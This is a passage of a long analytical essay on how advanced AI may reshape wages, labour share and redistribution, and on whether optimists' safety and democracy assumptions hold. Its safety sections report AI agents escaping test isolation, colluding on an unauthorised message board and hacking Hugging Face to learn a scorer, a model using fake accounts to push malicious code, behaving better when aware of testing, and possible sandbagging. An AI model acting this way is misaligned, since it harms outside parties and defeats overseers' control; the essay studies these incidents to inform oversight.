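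The most important choice in the model is whether AI helps a worker with a task or takes it over. If AI makes an accountant faster, the firm still pays the accountant, but if AI does the accounts by itself, the whole wage for that work goes to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves very little by switching. Automation sometimes also creates new tasks for people, which returns part of the income to workers.

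| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of today's work that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
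| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour receives 45 percent of an economy that is 1.32 times as large as it would have been:

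0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. Workers' total income is almost exactly the same in both cases, at about $20 trillion, which is 60 percent of the economy without AI but a smaller share of the economy with it. Owners of capital get the whole gain of nearly $11 trillion, which raises their income by 81 percent.

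The same total includes a large transfer between workers. Cognitive occupations have 21.5 percent fewer jobs than in 2026, and their total pay is 31 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Other occupations gain nearly as much as cognitive occupations lose. Making up the cognitive workers' loss would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers this large in response to new technology, and they note that American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went without compensation.

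The average wage is more sensitive to the supply of capital than to anything else tested. In the extreme scenario it rises 9.7 percent, but it would fall 9.2 percent if investors were much slower to add data centres and other capital, and rise 30 percent if they could add any amount without changing the return. If employers could cut pay freely, wages for cognitive work would fall 42 percent and hardly anyone would lose a job for long. If pay hardly moved, unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24 percent.

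The model also leaves out several things that could hurt workers. It has no capable robots, so electricians and care workers are safe by assumption. In the model, a displaced manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but in reality workers who change occupation usually take a pay cut. But some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations AI affects would shrink at all. Others thought that the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated what the data already show. Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing (Brown, 2026, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*).

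### Tabarrok's case that compensation is affordable

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks these results are better news than they look. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he welcomes the calculation above as the central point of his own paper, that a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth just as much. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) assumes an economy that would grow 2 percent a year without AI and pay 60 percent of its income to labour. Under those assumptions, the table shows the growth that would leave workers' total income after ten years at least as high as it would have been without AI.

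| Labour share after ten years | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 45% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 22% |

The 4 to 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas expect would therefore protect workers as a group until their share fell below about 45 to 50 percent. Under full automation the share could approach zero, and then no plausible growth rate would be enough.

Tabarrok also thinks that compensating the cognitive workers would be easier than Korinek and colleagues suggest, for three reasons:

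1. Much of the adjustment would happen without anyone losing a job. An accountant retires, and a young person who might have replaced her trains as a nurse. He admits that this would not help much by 2030, but it would over ten years.
2. Governments could tax wages less and consumption more. If workers do 45 percent of the spending, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves them 55 cents, because owners of capital pay the rest. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would give workers 2.75 percent of GDP.
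3. Governments have paid large sums quickly before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery.

The precedents are the weakest part because one lasted only for a short emergency and the other was a single settlement, while the extreme scenario requires 9 percent of GDP every year. The tax shift would also save workers less if they spent a larger share of their income than owners did. If workers did 60 percent of the spending, they would save only 40 cents on the dollar.

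Growth can also be too small to compensate workers easily for their losses. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which AI replaces many people but makes their work only moderately cheaper, new tasks do not appear and capital is hard to add. GDP rises 7.2 percent, but fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. The winners would have little reason to agree to this, since they would keep only about a sixth of the gain. Compensation is therefore easier when AI is very good at its work than when it is just good enough to replace people.

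The total amount of work could also fall without mass unemployment if everyone worked fewer hours. Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that Americans' working hours have fallen about 40 percent since 1870, from nearly 3,000 a year to about 1,800, with no matching rise in unemployment. People could afford to work less because hourly pay rose so much. If AI lowers hourly pay, they would need another source of income before they could choose shorter hours.

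### "Life after work"

In *Life after work* (2025), Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that wages will collapse but still expect most people to become much richer. People also get income from investments, rent, pensions and benefits, and these could grow enormously when machines do all the work. Their example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce but only citizens can get most government benefits. Citizens can retire at 50, with a minimum pension worth more than $5,700 a month. After full automation, everyone could live like a Qatari citizen, with thousands of robots in place of the migrants.

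Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would cost $40 trillion a year, which is more than today's GDP but only about an eighth of an economy ten times as large. The same share of GDP in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would provide about $21,000 per adult.

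For people with few assets, the argument depends heavily on those payments. Suppose full automation multiplies the value of investments by ten and they pay 8 percent a year. A person with $300,000 in a pension fund would have $3 million and an income of $240,000. A young renter with $2,000 in shares would have $20,000 and an income of $1,600, plus any wage they could still earn, which would be limited by the cost of a machine that could do the same work. Barnett and colleagues say that people like the renter might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but they consider this risk quite small in rich democracies.

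Advocates of rapid development expect the new wealth to be shared because rich countries have steadily become more generous. Government social spending has risen from less than a tenth of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent today, despite any opposition from the wealthy. This is good evidence that rich societies are willing to share. But the money came largely from taxes on wages, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that these taxes may raise less just when people need redistribution most. If so, continuing the trend would require new taxes on capital or consumption, and voters would still need the power to make owners of capital pay.

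The think tank ITIF (2026) disagrees that governments should prepare by taxing capital more. It expects most displaced workers to find other jobs, as in earlier waves of automation, and recommends training and wider use of AI. That may be right while people can still do things machines can't, but it doesn't address the scenario in "Life after work", where displaced workers have no other jobs to move to.

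### What different ways of sharing would pay

The simplest proposal is a universal basic income. Its cost depends almost entirely on the size of the economy, as these figures for 270 million American adults show.

| | Today ($32 trillion) | Extreme scenario, 2030 ($44.4 trillion) | Ten times today's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment from 10% of GDP | $12,000 | $16,000 | $119,000 |
| Share of GDP needed to pay $12,000 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
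| Share of GDP needed to pay $100,000 | 84% | 61% | 8% |

Musk's "universal high income" would therefore be impossible today if high means $100,000, and fairly cheap in an economy ten times as large. A government could start with a small payment and raise it as output grew. Either way, it would have to decide who pays. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that an equal payment leaves the dollar gap between any two people unchanged, so the effect on inequality comes mostly from the tax that funds it. They also note that trials of basic income have generally found little reduction in work, though no country has adopted a basic income permanently.

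Another approach is to give people capital instead of cash. A public fund could hold shares for everyone and pay out the profits. Ownership is now very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and shares in public companies more than 0.9. In the Anthropic Institute's model, a fund that owned a fifth of all American capital in 2030 would pay each adult about $5,600 a year without AI and $11,300 in the extreme scenario. The payment would double without a new law because it would rise as income shifted from workers to owners of capital. Growiec and colleagues favour this approach, but they say people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

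In his 2021 essay, Altman proposed financing the fund with two annual taxes. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. He valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, so the taxes would have raised $2 trillion a year, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. He expected both values to roughly double in a decade. After allowing for the taxes to lower prices somewhat, he estimated that each adult would then receive about $13,500 a year, which would be a useful addition to a wage but not much to live on alone.

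Other taxes have different weaknesses:

- Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it does not make it disappear. But land and other natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so even taking all of it would pay each American adult only about $5,900 a year today.
- A tax on the use of AI models might work well at first. Growiec and colleagues expect it to raise less and less as software becomes abundant and the profits move to scarce hardware, such as chips and robots.
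- A tax on that hardware targets the right income, but companies can build data centres in another country. Governments would have to cooperate, or sell permits before anyone builds.
- A consumption tax is harder to escape and does less to discourage investment. However, it would miss output that AI systems used for their own purposes, and it takes a larger share of income from poor people, who save less.

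Governments could also try to influence wages before any redistribution. In a July 2026 letter, economists asked leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who also signed the letter, called for democratic choices "rather than letting market forces play out".

The equations of Korinek and colleagues give a rough idea of what this could achieve. In the extreme scenario with full employment, increasing the share of AI's work done alongside people from a tenth to half would raise the average wage by 13 percent instead of 6.5 percent, but GDP would grow by 33 percent instead of 43 percent. The letter doesn't explain how a government would get companies to choose tools that help workers over tools that replace them, and companies that sell full automation have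 good reason to resist.

### If lost wages reduce spending

All these payments assume that the extra output really appears. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes how job losses could prevent that:

1. A firm replaces workers with AI to cut costs. For that firm alone, this makes sense.
2. When many firms do the same, workers have less to spend, and sales fall short of what firms expected.
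3. Lower profits push firms to cut costs again, so they replace more workers.

Labour's share of income depends on how quickly new jobs appear. If they appear faster than AI removes old ones, the share does not fall. If they appear somewhat more slowly, it falls and then stabilises. If AI improves and spreads too fast for either outcome, the process reinforces itself and the share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes.

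The loop exists because workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners do. If workers spend 70 cents and owners 30, moving $1 trillion from wages to profits cuts consumer spending by $400 billion. The workers most exposed to AI also tend to be well paid, and the top fifth of American earners do roughly half to two thirds of all consumer spending. Many of these workers have mortgages that banks approved assuming a steady professional salary, so their lost income could also hurt lenders.

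Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. He assumes, for mathematical convenience rather than from data, that the shares workers and owners spend always add up to one. Investment by owners or payments from the government could make up for the lost spending, and central banks could cut interest rates. The loop would be most dangerous if companies stopped building while they were laying off workers.

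### Countries without AI companies

The relatives in Nepal of a migrant working in Qatar have no claim on a Qatari pension. Similarly, people in a country without AI companies would have no automatic claim on the profits of American or Chinese ones. Suppose a call centre in Manila replaces its staff with an AI service from California. The staff's wages used to support local shops and pay local taxes, but part of that money now goes abroad in subscription fees. Growiec and colleagues observe that this can even reduce inequality within the poorer country, because the richest owners live elsewhere, but it does so by lowering the country's total income.

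In *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Amodei suggests a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth in the developing world. Half would come from using AI to make better economic decisions, and half from the natural spread of technologies that AI had helped to develop. At that rate, an average income of $2,000 a year would rise to about $31,000 in 15 years.

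Poor countries have usually grown quickly by putting underused workers into factories, with machines and know-how from richer countries. *What Happens to Developing Countries in an AI-Driven World*, a summary of an interview with Amodei, gives a similar account of this catch-up growth. Cheap labour attracts the factories. If a garment worker costs $20 an hour in a rich country and $1.50 in a poor one, a company saves $18.50 on each hour of work it moves there. Once a robot can do the job anywhere for $3 an hour, moving saves only $1.50, which may not cover shipping and delays. If the robot's cost falls below $1.50, the poor country's workers no longer cost less than the robot.

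Poor countries would still gain as consumers, without having AI companies of their own. A village without a doctor could get good medical advice, and farmers could get better seeds and forecasts. Countries with copper or other scarce minerals could also charge more for them, though the money might go to a few mine owners. These benefits could make life much better even if growth stayed far below 20 percent.

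The ideas in the interview summary include data centres in Africa, a pharmaceutical industry that uses AI, and philanthropy from people who have made fortunes in AI. Data centres need few workers once built, so a country would benefit mainly from owning or taxing them. Philanthropy depends on the donors, and poor countries could get a more dependable income by taxing AI companies on their local sales. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar rule for a public fund, in which each company would contribute according to its domestic sales, so it could not avoid paying by moving its headquarters. But a country with few paying customers would collect little, and a company could threaten to withdraw a service that local hospitals and schools relied on.

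## The assumption that advanced AI will be safe

Sharing the new wealth would do people little good if the AI systems producing it stopped doing what people wanted. Most of the economic forecasts leave out this possibility, and the optimistic essays deal with it in very different ways.

### How the optimists treat safety

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman says developers should be able to "robustly guarantee" alignment before they make superintelligence cheap. His example of misalignment is the social media feed, which learns what keeps people scrolling and overrides their long-term wishes. He also warns that a small misalignment can do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. But he offers no method for guaranteeing alignment. He is more confident about what comes afterwards, when he expects some things to go badly wrong but thinks that "we will learn and adapt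 quickly".

Amodei assumes that the alignment problem has been solved, and describes a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". Laws on clinical trials slow research down, and he writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get round such limits. If the AI is not aligned, he says, "we're back to talking about risks". His forecast of a century of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years therefore depends on AI that obeys rules even when they slow it down. He wrote about the risks at length in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he was still optimistic, but thought that governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong.

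Andreessen (2023) denies that there is a problem to solve, arguing in "Why AI Will Save the World" that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. His reason, quoted in Fortune (2023), is that AI has no goals "because it's not alive" and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. According to Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he calls the fear of killer AI a category error because evolution shaped living things to struggle for survival, whereas AI is maths and code.

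He may well be right that AI has no survival instinct, but a system does not have to be alive to act as if it had a goal. A chess program will protect its queen because losing the queen makes it less likely to win. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI much smarter than people would very likely be goal-directed too, and would very likely pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's methods.

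Many researchers who worry about alignment are less certain that advanced AI will be safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. He would probably choose the considered wishes of his favourite model, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average person. Even one person's estimates of the danger can vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying both that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years and that he really thought the existential risk was above 50 percent.

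### Which failures people could recover from

Altman's confidence in learning from mistakes is reasonable for some kinds of failure and not for others.

| Failure | Example | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems gain money, computers and influence, and resist being shut down | Early on, yes; not once they can stop people from shutting them down |
| Biological misuse | Terrorists use AI to help them make a dangerous virus | Societies probably could, but many people might die first |
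| Cyber misuse | Criminals use AI to shut down hospitals or a power grid | Usually, at a high cost |
| An accident that destroys trust or value | A medical AI gives thousands of patients the same wrong dose | Yes, though the public might reject useful AI for decades |

The last row should worry even people who think a loss of control is science fiction. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power. A bad enough AI accident could provoke a similar reaction against AI in medicine, and patients would then go without treatments that AI could have found.

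Developers can learn from a data breach and make another less likely, but if a failure ends human control, the lesson comes too late. The optimists' best reply is that small failures will come first and people can learn from those, as they have with most technologies. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get bigger. In that case, a small failure might not come first, or might look nothing like the large one.

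### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. The AI agents were supposed to work separately, without the internet, but they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

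No person told the agents to carry out the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up when they were stuck, so they looked for ways to cheat. Most of them already had the right answers but thought the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. The program made no such check, and the agents' work did not improve their scores.

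This is strong evidence against Andreessen's argument. The agents were not alive, yet they pursued a score for days and found ways round obstacles. Some abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group later. People who fear a loss of control have long predicted this behaviour, because access to more computers helps with almost any goal. OpenAI owned the agents throughout, but for more than a week nobody there was controlling them.

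The attack is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. The agents were trying to get a good score, interfered with each other, and did not all take part. Some left the message board after identifying the attack as unethical. Scientific American reported that the damage disclosed so far was limited, and OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. But if a model misbehaved in 20 percent of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 2,000 cases in every million runs. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim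 may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to spot.

### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's models have broken into real systems too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

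Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. If each incident took up one record, the rate was about one in 47,000. By the rule doctors use for side effects in drug trials, a company would need about 141,000 tests without an incident to rule out a higher rate.

The rate can be far higher in different circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In all these tests, Claude was running without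 its usual safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users would probably see much less of this behaviour. But an average over many easy tests could hide a serious problem that appears mostly in hard ones.

Newer models have behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models are more aware of being tested. If the second is right, their scores could improve without their behaviour improving outside tests.

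### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A model could be unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it isn't capable enough, because it has no tendency to, or because safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* uses all three reasons. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways the company has missed. It is less sure about the safeguards, and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned in everything it did and nobody knew.

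Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. That is higher than in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible".

METR reviewed the new rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

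The review was fairly short and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

Their reason for expecting low risk matters more than the rating, because that reason will stop applying if the optimists are right about AI. Premise 1 of the case for abundance is that AI will become extremely capable, and METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If limited capabilities are the main protection, the progress that is supposed to bring abundance will also remove that protection, and alignment and safeguards will have to improve in time to replace it.

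In May, METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

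Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether its training merely taught it to game them. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

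### Finding and fixing problems in use

Optimists reply that people have usually made new technology safe by using it, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. OpenAI did make many changes after July. It paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold. It began training models to stop when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause whatever the model is doing.

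Developers have to notice a problem before they can fix it. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and getting online without permission in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. At Anthropic, one incident from January went unnoticed until August.

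Developers may also notice a problem without fixing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames its incidents partly on weak security and partly on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in reports on earlier models. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to check whether a developer's fixes address the root causes of an incident, a check that could take weeks or months. The developer might be training its next model by then.

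Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)). The incidents also do not clearly support learning by deployment. They happened during tests, so selling products to more people sooner would not necessarily have revealed them.

### Whether customers will pay for safety

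Another reply is that companies will make AI safe because customers want reliable products. This is partly right. A business will not keep paying for an agent that deletes its files, and a hospital that finds its AI adviser recommending wrong doses will look for another one. The market works best for failures like these, where the customer suffers the harm and can see what caused it.

Commercial pressure to make AI safe works less well when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. If an agent finishes a client's project by breaking into a stranger's computer, the client may be delighted with the result. Customers also want persistence, because an agent that keeps going when a task gets hard is more useful than one that gives up. But persistence at impossible tasks was one of the causes of the Hugging Face attack.

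The companies' behaviour is also mixed. OpenAI accepted significant delays to its research after the attack. But in late July, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. OpenAI has since said that a research model it never meant to release carried out most of the attack, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

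Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that it can build AI responsibly and its rivals have to follow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei lists things Anthropic did for safety over the past year, including support for a California AI safety law and strong safeguards against biological misuse. He says such misuse is a real threat because Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

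He describes these measures as very costly to the company commercially. That is good evidence of sincerity, but it counts against the argument that demand rewards safety, since safety measures that customers paid for would not be a sacrifice. Nathan Calvin, the critic he was answering, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company whose rivals are close behind may find such promises hard to keep, even if it makes them sincerely.

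### Using AI for safety research

The optimists' most promising reply is that AI can help make AI safe. It already does some of this work. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious. One person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 380 years to spend five minutes on each flagged record.

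However, Anthropic had to search again partly because an earlier AI search had missed a set of records. Claude was also checking the behaviour of other Claude models. That is fine if Claude is an honest and careful reviewer, but whether it is one is part of what Anthropic needs to find out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers the threat of diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. If some of those tasks were safety research, each result might look normal on its own even though together they left people with weaker safeguards.

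AI has made major progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in full. Some safety work can also be checked. If an AI system finds a flaw in software, an engineer can confirm and fix it. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a much smarter system will stay honest when it has the chance to take control. AI could therefore greatly speed up security research while producing ideas about alignment faster than people can tell which ones work. Researchers might find better tests, perhaps with AI's help, but a plan that counts on this has to allow time for it.

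### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people should speed up technologies that protect them before those that could harm them. He agrees with accelerationists that growth has been massively good for people and that delay does great harm. But Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, rejects building whatever comes next. *d/acc* stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He favours technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority, since the people at the centre can be dangerous too.

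His main example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring gives early warning, air filters slow the virus down, and people carry small testers that can detect it in a breath. Hospitals can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. About 60 percent of people wear masks or stay at home when their testers prompt them to, and the disease dies out. For example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters halve that number to 1.5, and 60 percent of infected people then avoid passing the virus on, each case leads to only 0.6 new ones.

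These defences would work whether the virus came from nature, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI assistant. Nobody would have to predict which AI model the terrorist would use or persuade every developer to block it. Better computer security would similarly protect people from both criminals and agents like OpenAI's that attack without being told to.

Defence is harder against AI that is much more capable than the people defending themselves. Defences also take time to install, because buildings need filters and hospitals need equipment, while an attacker may need only one weakness that nobody has fixed. Buterin says the most compelling criticism he received was that there may not be time to build all these defences if AI as capable as people is three years away and superintelligence another three. People would then also have to slow down the dangerous technologies.

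He responds by considering what rules he would support if time were short. He is wary of detailed rules because they go out of date. A proposed California law, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very good model for about $6 million. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

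Buterin would start with legal liability, which makes someone pay for harm whatever technology caused it. This would help with the market's main weakness by making companies take account of damage to people who are not their customers. Users who could be liable would have reason to choose AI they can control. Developers and the companies that run AI services could also be liable, because they are more likely to have the money to pay. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power temporarily.

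He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give every company a strong reason to improve its security. But if OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's computers to cause a disaster, Hugging Face might have had to pay for an attack that began at another company. Liability would also be least useful against the worst outcome, a failure that left people unable to enforce the law, because no court could then collect damages.

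## The assumption that democratic government will hold

A court cannot collect damages from a company or government powerful enough to ignore it. A company or government could become that powerful even if AI always did exactly what its owner wanted. Every plan for sharing the new wealth assumes that someone will tax the owners of AI, pass the money on, and stop the owners from using AI to escape the law. Democratic governments do this partly because voters can remove them. The case for abundance therefore depends on voters keeping their power while machines take over their work.

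### Amodei's doubts about democracy

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace. Unlike doctors treating malaria, people in a political conflict face opponents who can also use AI. AI also seems likely to improve surveillance and propaganda, which dictators rely on.

He also says AI could advise dissidents on how to organise, make court decisions more consistent, and help people claim benefits they are entitled to. He is much less confident about these ideas than about biology. The advice would reach dissidents only if their government could not block it.

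In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei is more specific about the dangers. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, but armed drones would not. AI could also read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Some of this might be legal even in the United States. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution, and AI could sort through the recordings, which nobody could do before.

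Of the possible culprits, the Chinese Communist Party worries him most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. The companies lack the legitimacy of a state, but they have the best models and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that power had concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026).

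Concentrated wealth could have a similar effect without drones. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2 percent of American GDP, which would be roughly $600 billion today, and Amodei puts Elon Musk's at about $700 billion. He can imagine AI and chip companies worth $30 trillion, in which case a person who owned a tenth of them would have $3 trillion, or about 10 percent of today's GDP. These percentages compare accumulated wealth with one year's output, so they are not shares of national income. Amodei also worries that the government now depends on data centres for much of the country's growth, while technology companies have become reluctant to criticise it.

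### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's answer to foreign dictatorships is what he calls an "entente". In his 2024 essay, it works like this:

1. A group of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds powerful AI quickly, and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its rivals.
2. It uses its lead to gain military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
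4. As more countries join, the remaining rivals find that they would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

Amodei hoped the coalition could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* later added that members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect their own citizens. For the United States, he suggests banning fully autonomous weapons at home and stopping the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. These rules would make the coalition much more attractive to its citizens, but it is unclear who would enforce them against its strongest member.

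Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks the plan would be disastrous. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls it a "suicide race" that both sides lose whoever finishes first, because he expects companies to build AI that matches people at all mental work before anyone knows how to control it. In his view, if democracies race, China will too, and both will neglect safety. Current Affairs also objects that Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies requires an arms race, and calls this outlook "childlike".

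Supporters of the entente reply that if only the democracies hold back, an autocracy will take the lead and may keep it. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead could grow. Amodei thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He does not think a balance of power would be enough, because each power could still use AI to repress its own people.

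Both sides describe real dangers, and the choice between racing and holding back depends on how likely and how bad each danger is. Suppose racing would cut the chance of an autocracy dominating the world from 40 to 20 percent, but raise the chance of people losing control of AI from 10 to 25 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, racing is slightly better, because the total risk falls from 50 to 45 percent. If losing control is twice as bad as a permanent dictatorship, holding back is better. These numbers are invented, but small changes in them reverse the answer, so people who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether to race.

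One commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that this explains the dispute. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it, compared with the 5 to 25 percent the commenter attributed to him for an AI catastrophe.

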